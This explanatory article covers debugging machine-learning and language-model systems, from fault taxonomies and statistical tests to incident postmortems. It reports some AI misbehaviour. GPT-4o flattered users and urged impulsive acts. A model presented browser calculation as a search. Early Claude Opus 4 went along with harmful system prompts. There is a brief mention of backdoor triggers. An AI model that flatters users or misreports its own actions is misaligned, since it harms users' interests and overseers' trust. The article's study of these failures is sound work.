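# Debugging machine-learning systems and the role of interpretability in locating failures

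## What debugging a trained model involves

Debugging a machine-learning system means detecting, locating and fixing its faults, as Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) note in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* that some researchers use the word only for finding the cause of an error, while others, including themselves, also require fixing or mitigating the problem. Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering, but a trained model differs from a written program in ways that change the work.

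### Trained models and written code

A programmer can write rules for filtering spam. In machine learning, developers instead choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, called weights, collect example data, and set an objective, a formula that scores the model's outputs. A training algorithm then changes the weights in small steps to improve the score. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, the objective is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are given a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

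Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a deep learning system's source code holds only part of its decision logic, and that training and the structure of the network determine the rest. A network can therefore misbehave even when the code has no bugs, for example because its training set did not represent the cases it later encounters.

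A failure in ordinary code can be traced to a definite place. Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes the chain: an input causes the program to execute a defect, the defect puts a wrong value into the program's state, and that value leads to the failure a user sees. Zeller considers isolating this chain the main part of debugging and fixing the defect the smaller part. A neural network also computes its output through a definite series of arithmetic operations, and an engineer with access can replay all of them. But these operations involve millions or billions of weights, each of which contributes a little to a great many outputs, and no person chose any of them for a reason that could be mistaken. Engineers therefore have to look for the mistake in the data and the objective, or in the code around the model, which may well contain a faulty line.

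### Failures and faults

A failure is observable behaviour that the system should not show, and a fault is the cause of a failure. The distinction comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the main definitions. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, describes a service failure as a deviation from correct service, which occurs either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

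The second reason comes up constantly with trained models. A chatbot has no exact definition of correct output, as a sorting program does, although some developers publish a model spec, a document that describes how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers had three AI models judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published spec. Where the five models' responses diverged strongly, the judges' majority vote found all five noncompliant in 5.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% in a random sample, and a closer reading of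 such cases found principles in the spec that contradict each other. Pairs of judges reached the same verdict only about 70% of the time. The cases were deliberately hard, so this level of disagreement overstates how often ordinary outputs are in dispute. Still, someone debugging a model sometimes has to decide what it should have done before looking for a cause.

Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the model and the prompts, context handling, sampling code and hardware used to serve it. A fault can originate in any of these parts or earlier, in training.

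- Training data: about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment with a fictional misaligned AI entered the pretraining data of Claude Opus 4 without the text that explained the fiction, and an early version of the model repeated details of the story as fact, as Anthropic reported in the model's system card (2025).
- Reward: a signal that OpenAI designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to metaphors with creatures in them, and mentions of goblins multiplied, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).
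- Weights: in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), fine-tuning on some defective machines produced sudden jumps in the training error, which in some cases fully corrupted the model's weights.
- Prompt: an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer, in combination with other prompt changes, lowered the quality of Claude Code, a programming assistant, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained in April 2026.
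- Context handling, the code that decides which earlier parts of a conversation reach the model: a bug in the same product deleted the model's past reasoning on every turn instead of once, and users found it forgetful.
- Sampling code, which picks each token from the probabilities the model computes: a compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token from the candidates, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025.
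- Hardware: a defective processor can return wrong results with no error message, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that the training error often looks normal while this goes on.
- Unfamiliar inputs: a model that learned to judge opinions from reviews of one type of product can misjudge reviews of another, an example that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give of a less obvious bug.

These places overlap. If a broken chip damages the weights during training, replacing the chip afterwards does not repair the model. A single failure can also have several causes. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 complied far too readily when a system prompt (the standing instructions that open a conversation) asked for harmful behaviour. Anthropic's staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. They did not think this was the only cause, and they needed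 several different changes to the training to reduce the behaviour.

### The five steps

The work runs from noticing a failure to checking the repair. Each step takes something from the one before.

| Step | What it needs | When it is done |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Outputs from tests or real use, and some idea of correct behaviour | Someone can say what is wrong and show examples |
| Reproduce | The failing input, with the same model version, prompt, settings and serving conditions | The failure appears on demand, or at a known rate over repeated runs |
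| Locate | A failure that recurs, a list of suspects, and a way to change one suspect at a time | Removing the suspected cause stops the failure, and restoring it brings the failure back |
| Repair | The position of the fault, and the power to change that part | The cause is gone, or a patch blocks its effect |
| Verify | The original failing cases, new cases like them, and tests of other abilities | The failure has stopped or become acceptably rare, and nothing else has got worse |

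The Claude Code incident of spring 2026 shows all five. Users complained from early March. Anthropic's engineers could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither their own use of the product nor their evaluations reproduced the problems. Three separate changes were responsible. The last was the 25-word instruction, which shipped on April 16. Engineers located it by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each on a wider set of evaluations than they had used before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction on April 20, and Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on every change to that prompt.

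A team may notice a failure months before it finds the cause. OpenAI's staff first clearly saw the rise in goblins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, but first connected it to the cause only with GPT-5.4, the following year. Teams may also try a fix without first reproducing the failure. When Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the sampling bug on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, they rolled back the suspect code there anyway. That was prudent, but without a reproducible failure they had no direct way to test whether the rollback had fixed anything on that model.

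When the fault lies in training, repairing it usually takes at least as much work as finding it, because there is no line of code to correct. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the source of the goblin references, so the company added an instruction against them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. The tendency is still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the references. To address the problem in training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out examples containing creature words. Anthropic used an extra training dataset to treat the invented facts in Claude Opus 4, which largely but not completely removed them.

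Randomness makes verification harder too. Sampling code normally draws each token at random, so the same prompt can give a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a failure appears in one run out of twenty, a single rerun will look fine 95% of the time even without a repair, so one good answer is weak evidence that a repair worked. Verifying a repair therefore means comparing failure rates before and after it over many runs.

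### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so any user of a chatbot can apply one. A white-box method also uses the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input), or its gradients (which measure how much an output would shift if some number in the computation changed slightly). Outsiders can use white-box methods on models whose weights the developer has published, but for other models they need the developer to give them access.

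Some properties of a model cannot be tested by prompting it. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, collected 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged that only 29 could be tested by sending prompts. Much debugging is also ordinary software work on the parts around the model, such as reading the serving code or comparing the date of a complaint with the dates of recent releases.

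### Four degrees of interpretability

Interpretability covers any method that shows a person why a model behaves as it does. An investigator (the person or AI agent searching for the fault) can learn useful things without looking inside the network, though the term often suggests doing so. Four degrees of interpretability are worth distinguishing.

Records of which model version, prompt, settings and server produced an output give the least insight into the model, but they are sometimes enough to locate a fault. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who knows nothing about the model's workings can find a fault like this from a log of which server answered each request.

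Next, the investigator experiments on inputs by making a counterfactual edit, which changes one thing in the input, and watching whether the behaviour changes. Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, call this what-if analysis and recommend it for every model, because models can react in surprising ways to unseen data. In their example, a systematic search on a model that predicts credit default found that low values for just the two most recent card payments produced strikingly high predicted risk. Deleting lines from a system prompt is the same kind of experiment.

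An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, or one internal feature, contributed to an output. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an early use on a program that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. A model could sort the posts using accidental clues, such as the punctuation habits of particular authors, instead of the subject matter. Crowd workers looked at relevance scores for the words in ten examples and marked the words that should not have counted. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this for three rounds, and the model did better on new text after each one. The scoring method, LIME, works with any type of model, so attribution does not always require white-box access.

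An investigator can examine a model's activations or weights to find out what it computes on the way to its answer. CARE, a method in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, estimates the causal effect of individual neurons, identifies the faulty ones and searches for better weights for them. It lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks, in which someone has trained a model to misbehave when a secret trigger appears. How often debugging requires examining internals is disputed. Hall and Burt hold that transparency is "typically a prerequisite for debugging".

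### Which problems have tools

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether research on debugging addresses the faults that practitioners meet. From 486 papers, they kept 96 that propose or apply a debugging technique and test it on real faults. They compared the faults in these papers with a catalogue of fault types that Humbatova and colleagues had built from 1,059 items on GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. Of all the fault types in the catalogue or the papers, 48% were in both, 46.9% were in the catalogue but not addressed by any paper, and the rest, such as faults in trained weights, were only in the papers.

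The neglected fault types make up a larger share when weighted by how often people run into them. They account for 52.6% of the GitHub issues and 70.3% of the problems raised in the interviews. Tools exist for badly designed networks, mismatched data dimensions, poor training settings and unsuitable objectives. The survey found none for the misuse of programming libraries and graphics processors, for wrong inputs, or for errors in preparing data before training. Interviewees named missing preparation more often than any other problem, 22 times, and wrong preparation another 15 times. Such faults often produce no error. One interviewee described "a silent bug" in which the program ran even though the data had been loaded with its channels in the wrong order. Data quality counts as both addressed and neglected because researchers have methods for finding wrong labels but not for every way in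 which a dataset can be bad.

The percentages can make the research look more effective than it is, because a fault type counts as addressed if a single paper tackles it, however well the tool works. But the search covered only papers with words such as "bug", "fault", "debug" or "repair" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it may have missed interpretability work that uses other terms. The larger limitation is that the practitioner data date from 2019, before today's language models, and the catalogue has no category for prompts, rewards, context handling or sampling code. The figures describe teams that train their own, mostly smaller, networks.

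Nguyen and colleagues also went back to the interviews to see what made the neglected faults hard, and sorted the answers into 13 difficulties. The most common included data that need specialist processing, programming frameworks that are hard to use, and trouble understanding the model and its training. Better interpretability would help mainly with the last of these.

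## Noticing a failure and making it happen again

Many faults produce no error message, so someone has to notice that a model's answers have gotten worse. Developers of a deployed system rely mainly on test suites, comparisons between groups of users, complaints, and the impressions of people who know the model well.

### Signals after deployment

A test suite is a fixed set of inputs with a way of scoring the outputs. Engineers can run it on every version and compare the scores, but it covers only the behaviours that its designers thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, from July 2026, describes failures that staff saw when they began using a model trained for long-running tasks. The company's pre-release evaluations had not captured these failures, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations from them.

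Overall accuracy can also stay the same while a subgroup of users gets worse results, as Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) point out in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*. They interviewed 13 practitioners about monitoring deployed models. All 13 talked about watching performance and changes in the input data, but only five stressed fairness, bias and model versions.

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of users who still have the old one. This shows how people respond in real use. But if people like the faulty behavior, the faulty version wins, and a failure that both versions share may not show up.

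Complaints can concern things that nobody thought to test, but they are hard to interpret. In both its 2025 incident and the one in spring 2026, Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. People also don't complain about a failure they like. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and they count these emails among the first signs that something was wrong. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

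Finally, companies ask experienced staff to spend time using a new model before launch, which OpenAI's employees call a "vibe check". These experts may notice a problem that no metric covers, but their impression doesn't provide a failure rate and is easy to overrule when the metrics look good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of these signals played a part when OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. A sycophantic model puts pleasing the user ahead of honesty or the user's interests. The April version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

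OpenAI usually tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them in one candidate model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update in which each change had looked beneficial by itself. The changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

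Before launch, OpenAI's engineers made many candidates and put the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. Results from OpenAI's own test suites were generally good too. None of the suites used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published spec discourages it and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

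Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than the unease of a few specialists, which it later called the wrong decision.

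The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

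OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was itself too sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, which included GG, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. Because GG was also too sycophantic, comparing HH with it would have understated how sycophantic HH was.

The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the failure in training, so they were not an independent check on the reward. Adding more test users would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the flattery.

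OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch reviews. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a further method, which takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Graders then count undesired behaviours in the new answers. OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and checked its predictions for 20 behaviours against the rates it saw after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15, and the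 worst were off by a factor of about ten. An automated search of the replayed conversations would also have revealed the one new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI knew of from that period, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. This is only one case, though, and it was found in hindsight. The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a person or automated grader still has to recognise an answer as bad.

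### How small a drop a test can detect

Even when a test measures the right behaviour, the drop in score may be too small to distinguish from chance. Miller (2024) suggests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers should treat test questions as a random sample from a much larger set they could have asked. A score then has a standard error, the typical distance between the score and the one the larger set would give. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points.

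Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's August 2025 routing bug did at first, and lowers accuracy on those requests by 20 points. Average accuracy then falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points, a sixth of the standard error on a 1,000-question test. The test would detect this drop only slightly more often than it would raise a false alarm.

Engineers can calculate in advance how many questions they need. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula. If each version answers its own random set of questions, and accuracy falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of questions per version is:

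n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 90% to 87%, this is 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.113) / 0.0009, or about 1,770 questions. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many.

| Comparison | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 87%, different questions for each version | about 1,770 |
| 90% to 87%, same questions for both, with 5% of the results changing | about 430 |
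| 90% to 89.84%, the fault touching 0.8% of requests | about 556,000 |
| 90% to 70%, the same fault, testing only the requests it touches | about 60 |

The last two rows describe the same fault. An engineer who can separate the affected requests from the rest needs about 60 of them instead of more than half a million mixed ones, so it helps to break scores down by server, product or type of request. But an engineer who checks 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even when nothing is wrong.

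The second row uses fewer questions because it compares the versions question by question. A hard question tends to be hard for both versions, and the comparison cancels out this shared difficulty. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind, based on one that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test counts how many questions go from right to wrong and how many go from wrong to right, and ignores the rest. If the new version is no worse, the two counts should be about as even as heads and tails. The figure of 430 assumes that 4% of the questions go from right to wrong and 1% go the other way.

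The researchers tried the test on versions of open-weight models that are cheaper to run because they store numbers less precisely. One such version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.29 points lower than the original over 20,282 questions. Roughly 450 answers went from right to wrong and 390 from wrong to right. The researchers combined the results from different benchmarks in three ways, which gave probabilities of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6% that chance alone would produce so large a drop. They count a drop as real if any of the three is under 5%, a rule that allows more false alarms than a single test, so this detection is borderline. They also ran a smaller Llama model twice with the same command. About 1.3% of its results changed, in both directions, and its average moved by only 0.02 points. An imbalance between the two directions is therefore much better evidence of a fault than a changed answer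 alone.

Teams that often compare versions can save effort by dropping questions whose result never changes. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found that it got nearly half of them right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86% and 89% of the changed results in two later comparisons.

A test can also be less precise than it looks when its questions are related. Some reading tests ask many questions about the same passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. When a model's answers vary randomly, asking each question several times makes its score more precise. In one of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between models if they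 answer each question once, and 7.5 points if they answer it ten times. Published scores often come without any such calculation. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these statistics, notes that a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions could often be due to chance.

### What it takes to reproduce a failure

After someone notices a failure, an engineer tries to reproduce it under controlled conditions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the places where variation can enter an AI agent, a system that uses a model to take actions such as searching the web or editing code. Engineers can also use this list to check what they have to keep fixed or record.

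| Part of the system | What to save or keep fixed | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Input | System prompt, whole conversation, memory, retrieved documents, list of tools | Users see only part of it, and privacy rules may hide the rest from engineers |
| Version | The exact model and product build | Providers change models without notice |
| Settings | Temperature, other sampling settings and the random seed | Chat products often do not show them |
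| Serving conditions | Hardware, number format and batch size | They change with demand, and outsiders cannot control them |
| Surroundings | Results from tools, and copies of files and databases | Web pages and live data change |

A model's input includes much more than the user's last message. Two people can type the same question and get different answers because the product has added different memories or documents to the prompt. With an agent, a difference of one token can lead to a different search with different results, after which the two runs have little in common. Saving the tool results and replaying them keeps an engineer from investigating a difference that came only from a changed web page.

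It is hard for anyone outside the company to determine a model's exact version. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent short requests every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models to other programs. From the probabilities of single tokens, they statistically inferred 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked two of the providers about the changes, and neither would give details, though one said that it makes changes regularly. OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may give slightly different results over time and, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), offers a "system fingerprint" that helps them track changes.

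Even a company's engineers may use a different system from their customers. Anthropic was slow to reproduce the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions.

Privacy rules are a more direct obstacle to reproducing failures. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and in 2025 this kept them from examining the exchanges they needed. OpenAI replays conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve models, and it removes identifying details first. That protects users, but a failure that depends on a removed detail may not recur. Outsiders have even less data to work with. When OpenAI repeated its predictions using WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

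### Why the same request gives different answers

The temperature setting controls how randomly the sampling code picks tokens. A random seed lets a second run draw the same random numbers, but it has no effect on the rest of the system.

A language model can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

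The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is more probable, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

Researchers disagree about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to parallel computations that may finish in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this hardly ever matters when a language model is generating text. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The company's experiment supports its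 explanation, because all 1,000 answers were identical once it rewrote the calculations to use the same order at every batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Results can also vary with the hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero in 12 setups that differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, or fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation.

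Temperature zero is useful for finding small differences between two systems, but it can hide the failure an engineer is looking for. If users get a bad token 5% of the time at the normal temperature, and a good token is more probable, the bad one will not appear at temperature zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under study. It is usually better to keep the users' settings and repeat the request many times to measure the failure rate.

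The number of repetitions also matters. A failure that occurs in 0.8% of runs has only a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts, so an engineer who stops after 50 runs without seeing it has learned very little about whether it can be reproduced.

### Confirming a repair

After a repair, the engineer repeats the runs and hopes to see no failures. If the true failure rate is still p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.8% takes 373 clean runs by the exact formula, or 375 by the rule of three. If one of those 373 runs fails, the rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, so the repair remains unproven.

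An engineer needs far fewer runs to check a fix when the failure is easy to reproduce. If a prompt triggers the failure half the time, five clean runs after a patch are enough, because the chance of getting all five if the patch did nothing is only 3%. Those runs test only that prompt, however. A patch may block the case in the bug report and leave similar cases untouched, so the engineer also needs runs on varied inputs.

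Counting clean runs works when one output is enough to recognise the failure, as with a bug at Anthropic that occasionally put Thai characters into answers to English questions. It does not work for a general loss of accuracy, because even a healthy model that is right 90% of the time will give a wrong answer in one run out of ten. The engineer instead has to compare scores before and after the repair, using enough questions to make the comparison reliable.

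The runs also have to cover the conditions that trigger the failure. The compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. With a bug like that, 373 clean runs on an idle test server are weak evidence that a busy server will work correctly.

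## Finding which part of the system is at fault

Once an engineer can measure how often a failure occurs, the next step is to find which part of the system causes it. Engineers usually take one setup that fails and a similar one that works, then reduce the differences between them until only the fault is left. Programmers debugged ordinary software this way long before language models, and most of their procedures still apply. Anthropic's reports of September 2025 and April 2026 describe six faulty changes and how engineers found them.

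### Comparing platforms and versions

The easiest comparison is between copies of a system that should behave alike. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. If a model fails on one chip or service but works on the others, the weights are an unlikely cause, and the engineer can focus on what is specific to that chip or service.

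In August 2025 three faults were active at once, and Anthropic later worked out where each had struck.

| Fault | Introduced | Models | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Mainly Anthropic's own service; at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and under 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI |
| Out-of-place characters | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service only, on TPUs |
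| Most probable token dropped | August 25 or 26 (the report gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own service only, on TPUs |

The routing fault began while Anthropic was preparing servers for requests of up to a million tokens. Some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to those servers, 0.8% at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more there, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, its follow-ups probably went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. An engineer who repeated an affected user's question in a new conversation would most likely have reached a correct server and seen nothing wrong.

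Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. That change had worsened an earlier fault, so undoing it would have brought the misrouting back down towards 0.8% without ending it. The engineers corrected the routing rules on September 4, which was 30 days after the original fault began.

Anthropic found the second fault in eight days. A performance optimisation on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. These symptoms are easy to recognise in a single output. Anthropic rolled back the change on September 2 and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

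Anthropic's first public explanation covered only part of the problem. In a notice that Willison quoted at the time in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the company blamed an update to the software that runs its models. It said the update had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until August 28, and that it had rolled back the update for that model. But the routing fault on Sonnet 4 would not peak for another three days. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12, ten minutes before it announced that it had identified the root causes.

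### A compiler bug behind a workaround

The third fault was the hardest to diagnose because an earlier patch had hidden it. To choose each token, Anthropic's sampling code takes candidates in descending order of probability until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, then draws one of them at random. This prevents nonsensical choices. The models are too large for one chip and run on tens or more, so the code has to sort probabilities stored on different chips.

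Claude computes its probabilities in bf16, which uses 16 bits per number, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for fp32, which uses 32 bits and keeps more digits. A PyTorch tutorial gives the example of 1.00390625, which fp32 stores exactly but bf16 stores as 1 because it drops the last binary digit. By default, XLA, the compiler that translates code into TPU instructions, may switch some operations from bf16 to fp32 to save time.

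As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed. In a simplified example, one operation computes the highest probability as 0.501 in fp32, while another stores it in bf16, where it rounds to 0.5. A filter that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501 would then reject the most probable token. Anthropic's actual code was more complicated, but it could also drop the most probable token from the candidates.

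Engineers first noticed the missing token in December 2024, at temperature zero, and added a workaround for that setting. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision and rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. Because they believed they had fixed the root cause, they also removed the workaround.

The workaround had been masking a separate bug. An exact top-k operation returns the k largest numbers in a list. Anthropic used a faster, approximate version that may make mistakes among the smallest of those k numbers. These mistakes should be harmless because the model rarely outputs such improbable tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

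The bug was also hard to observe because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. An optimising compiler rearranges neighbouring operations, so adding a line that prints a value can change the instructions an engineer wants to inspect. Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

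Engineers first saw the bug on Haiku 3.5, a model for which Anthropic lists neither of the other faults, and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. They did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports fitted the same pattern. To find the cause, they wrote a short piece of code that triggered the error and sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm. The code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which ruled out an error in its logic and suggested that the fault was in how it ran on TPUs.

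Anthropic then found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been. The company switched to it, moved some more operations to fp32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency, while the XLA team worked on the compiler.

### Shrinking the failing case

The code that Anthropic sent to the XLA team is a minimal reproducing example, the smallest case that still shows the failure. To make one, an engineer removes part of the failing case and runs it again. If the failure disappears, the engineer puts the part back; otherwise, the part stays out. The engineer repeats this with other parts until removing any remaining part would make the failure disappear.

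A program can do this automatically, using a method called delta debugging. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller apply the same algorithm to a program's input, to changes in its code and to the statements it executes. A list of publications from Saarland University gives examples of such input, including a web page that makes a browser fail and a series of keystrokes that crashes a program. In another case, the method needed only 50 tests to find the one relevant difference among 3.8 billion differences in the timing of a program's parallel tasks.

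A small example helps mainly because it leaves fewer places to look. It is also easier to share. The XLA engineers could study a few lines of code without having Claude's weights or any user's conversation. But the person or program shrinking the example has to check after each step that the same failure still occurs. If someone shortens a long prompt until the model answers wrongly because it lacks information, the result is a minimal example of a different problem. When a failure is intermittent, each check requires repeated runs.

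### Searching the change history by halves

Sometimes engineers know only that the system worked last month and fails now. If they have kept every version, they can find the change that caused the failure by bisection, which halves the number of possible changes with each test. With 64 changes since the last good version, they first test the version that contains only the first 32. If it fails, the change they are looking for is among those 32, and if it works, the change is among the later ones. The next tests leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally one, so six tests are enough for 64 changes, and 20 are enough for a million.

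A noisy test makes the search much less reliable. If each of the six tests is independently correct 95% of the time, the probability that all six are correct is 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74. With the conventional 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate, that probability falls to 0.8³ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.44 if three of the six versions tested contain the fault.

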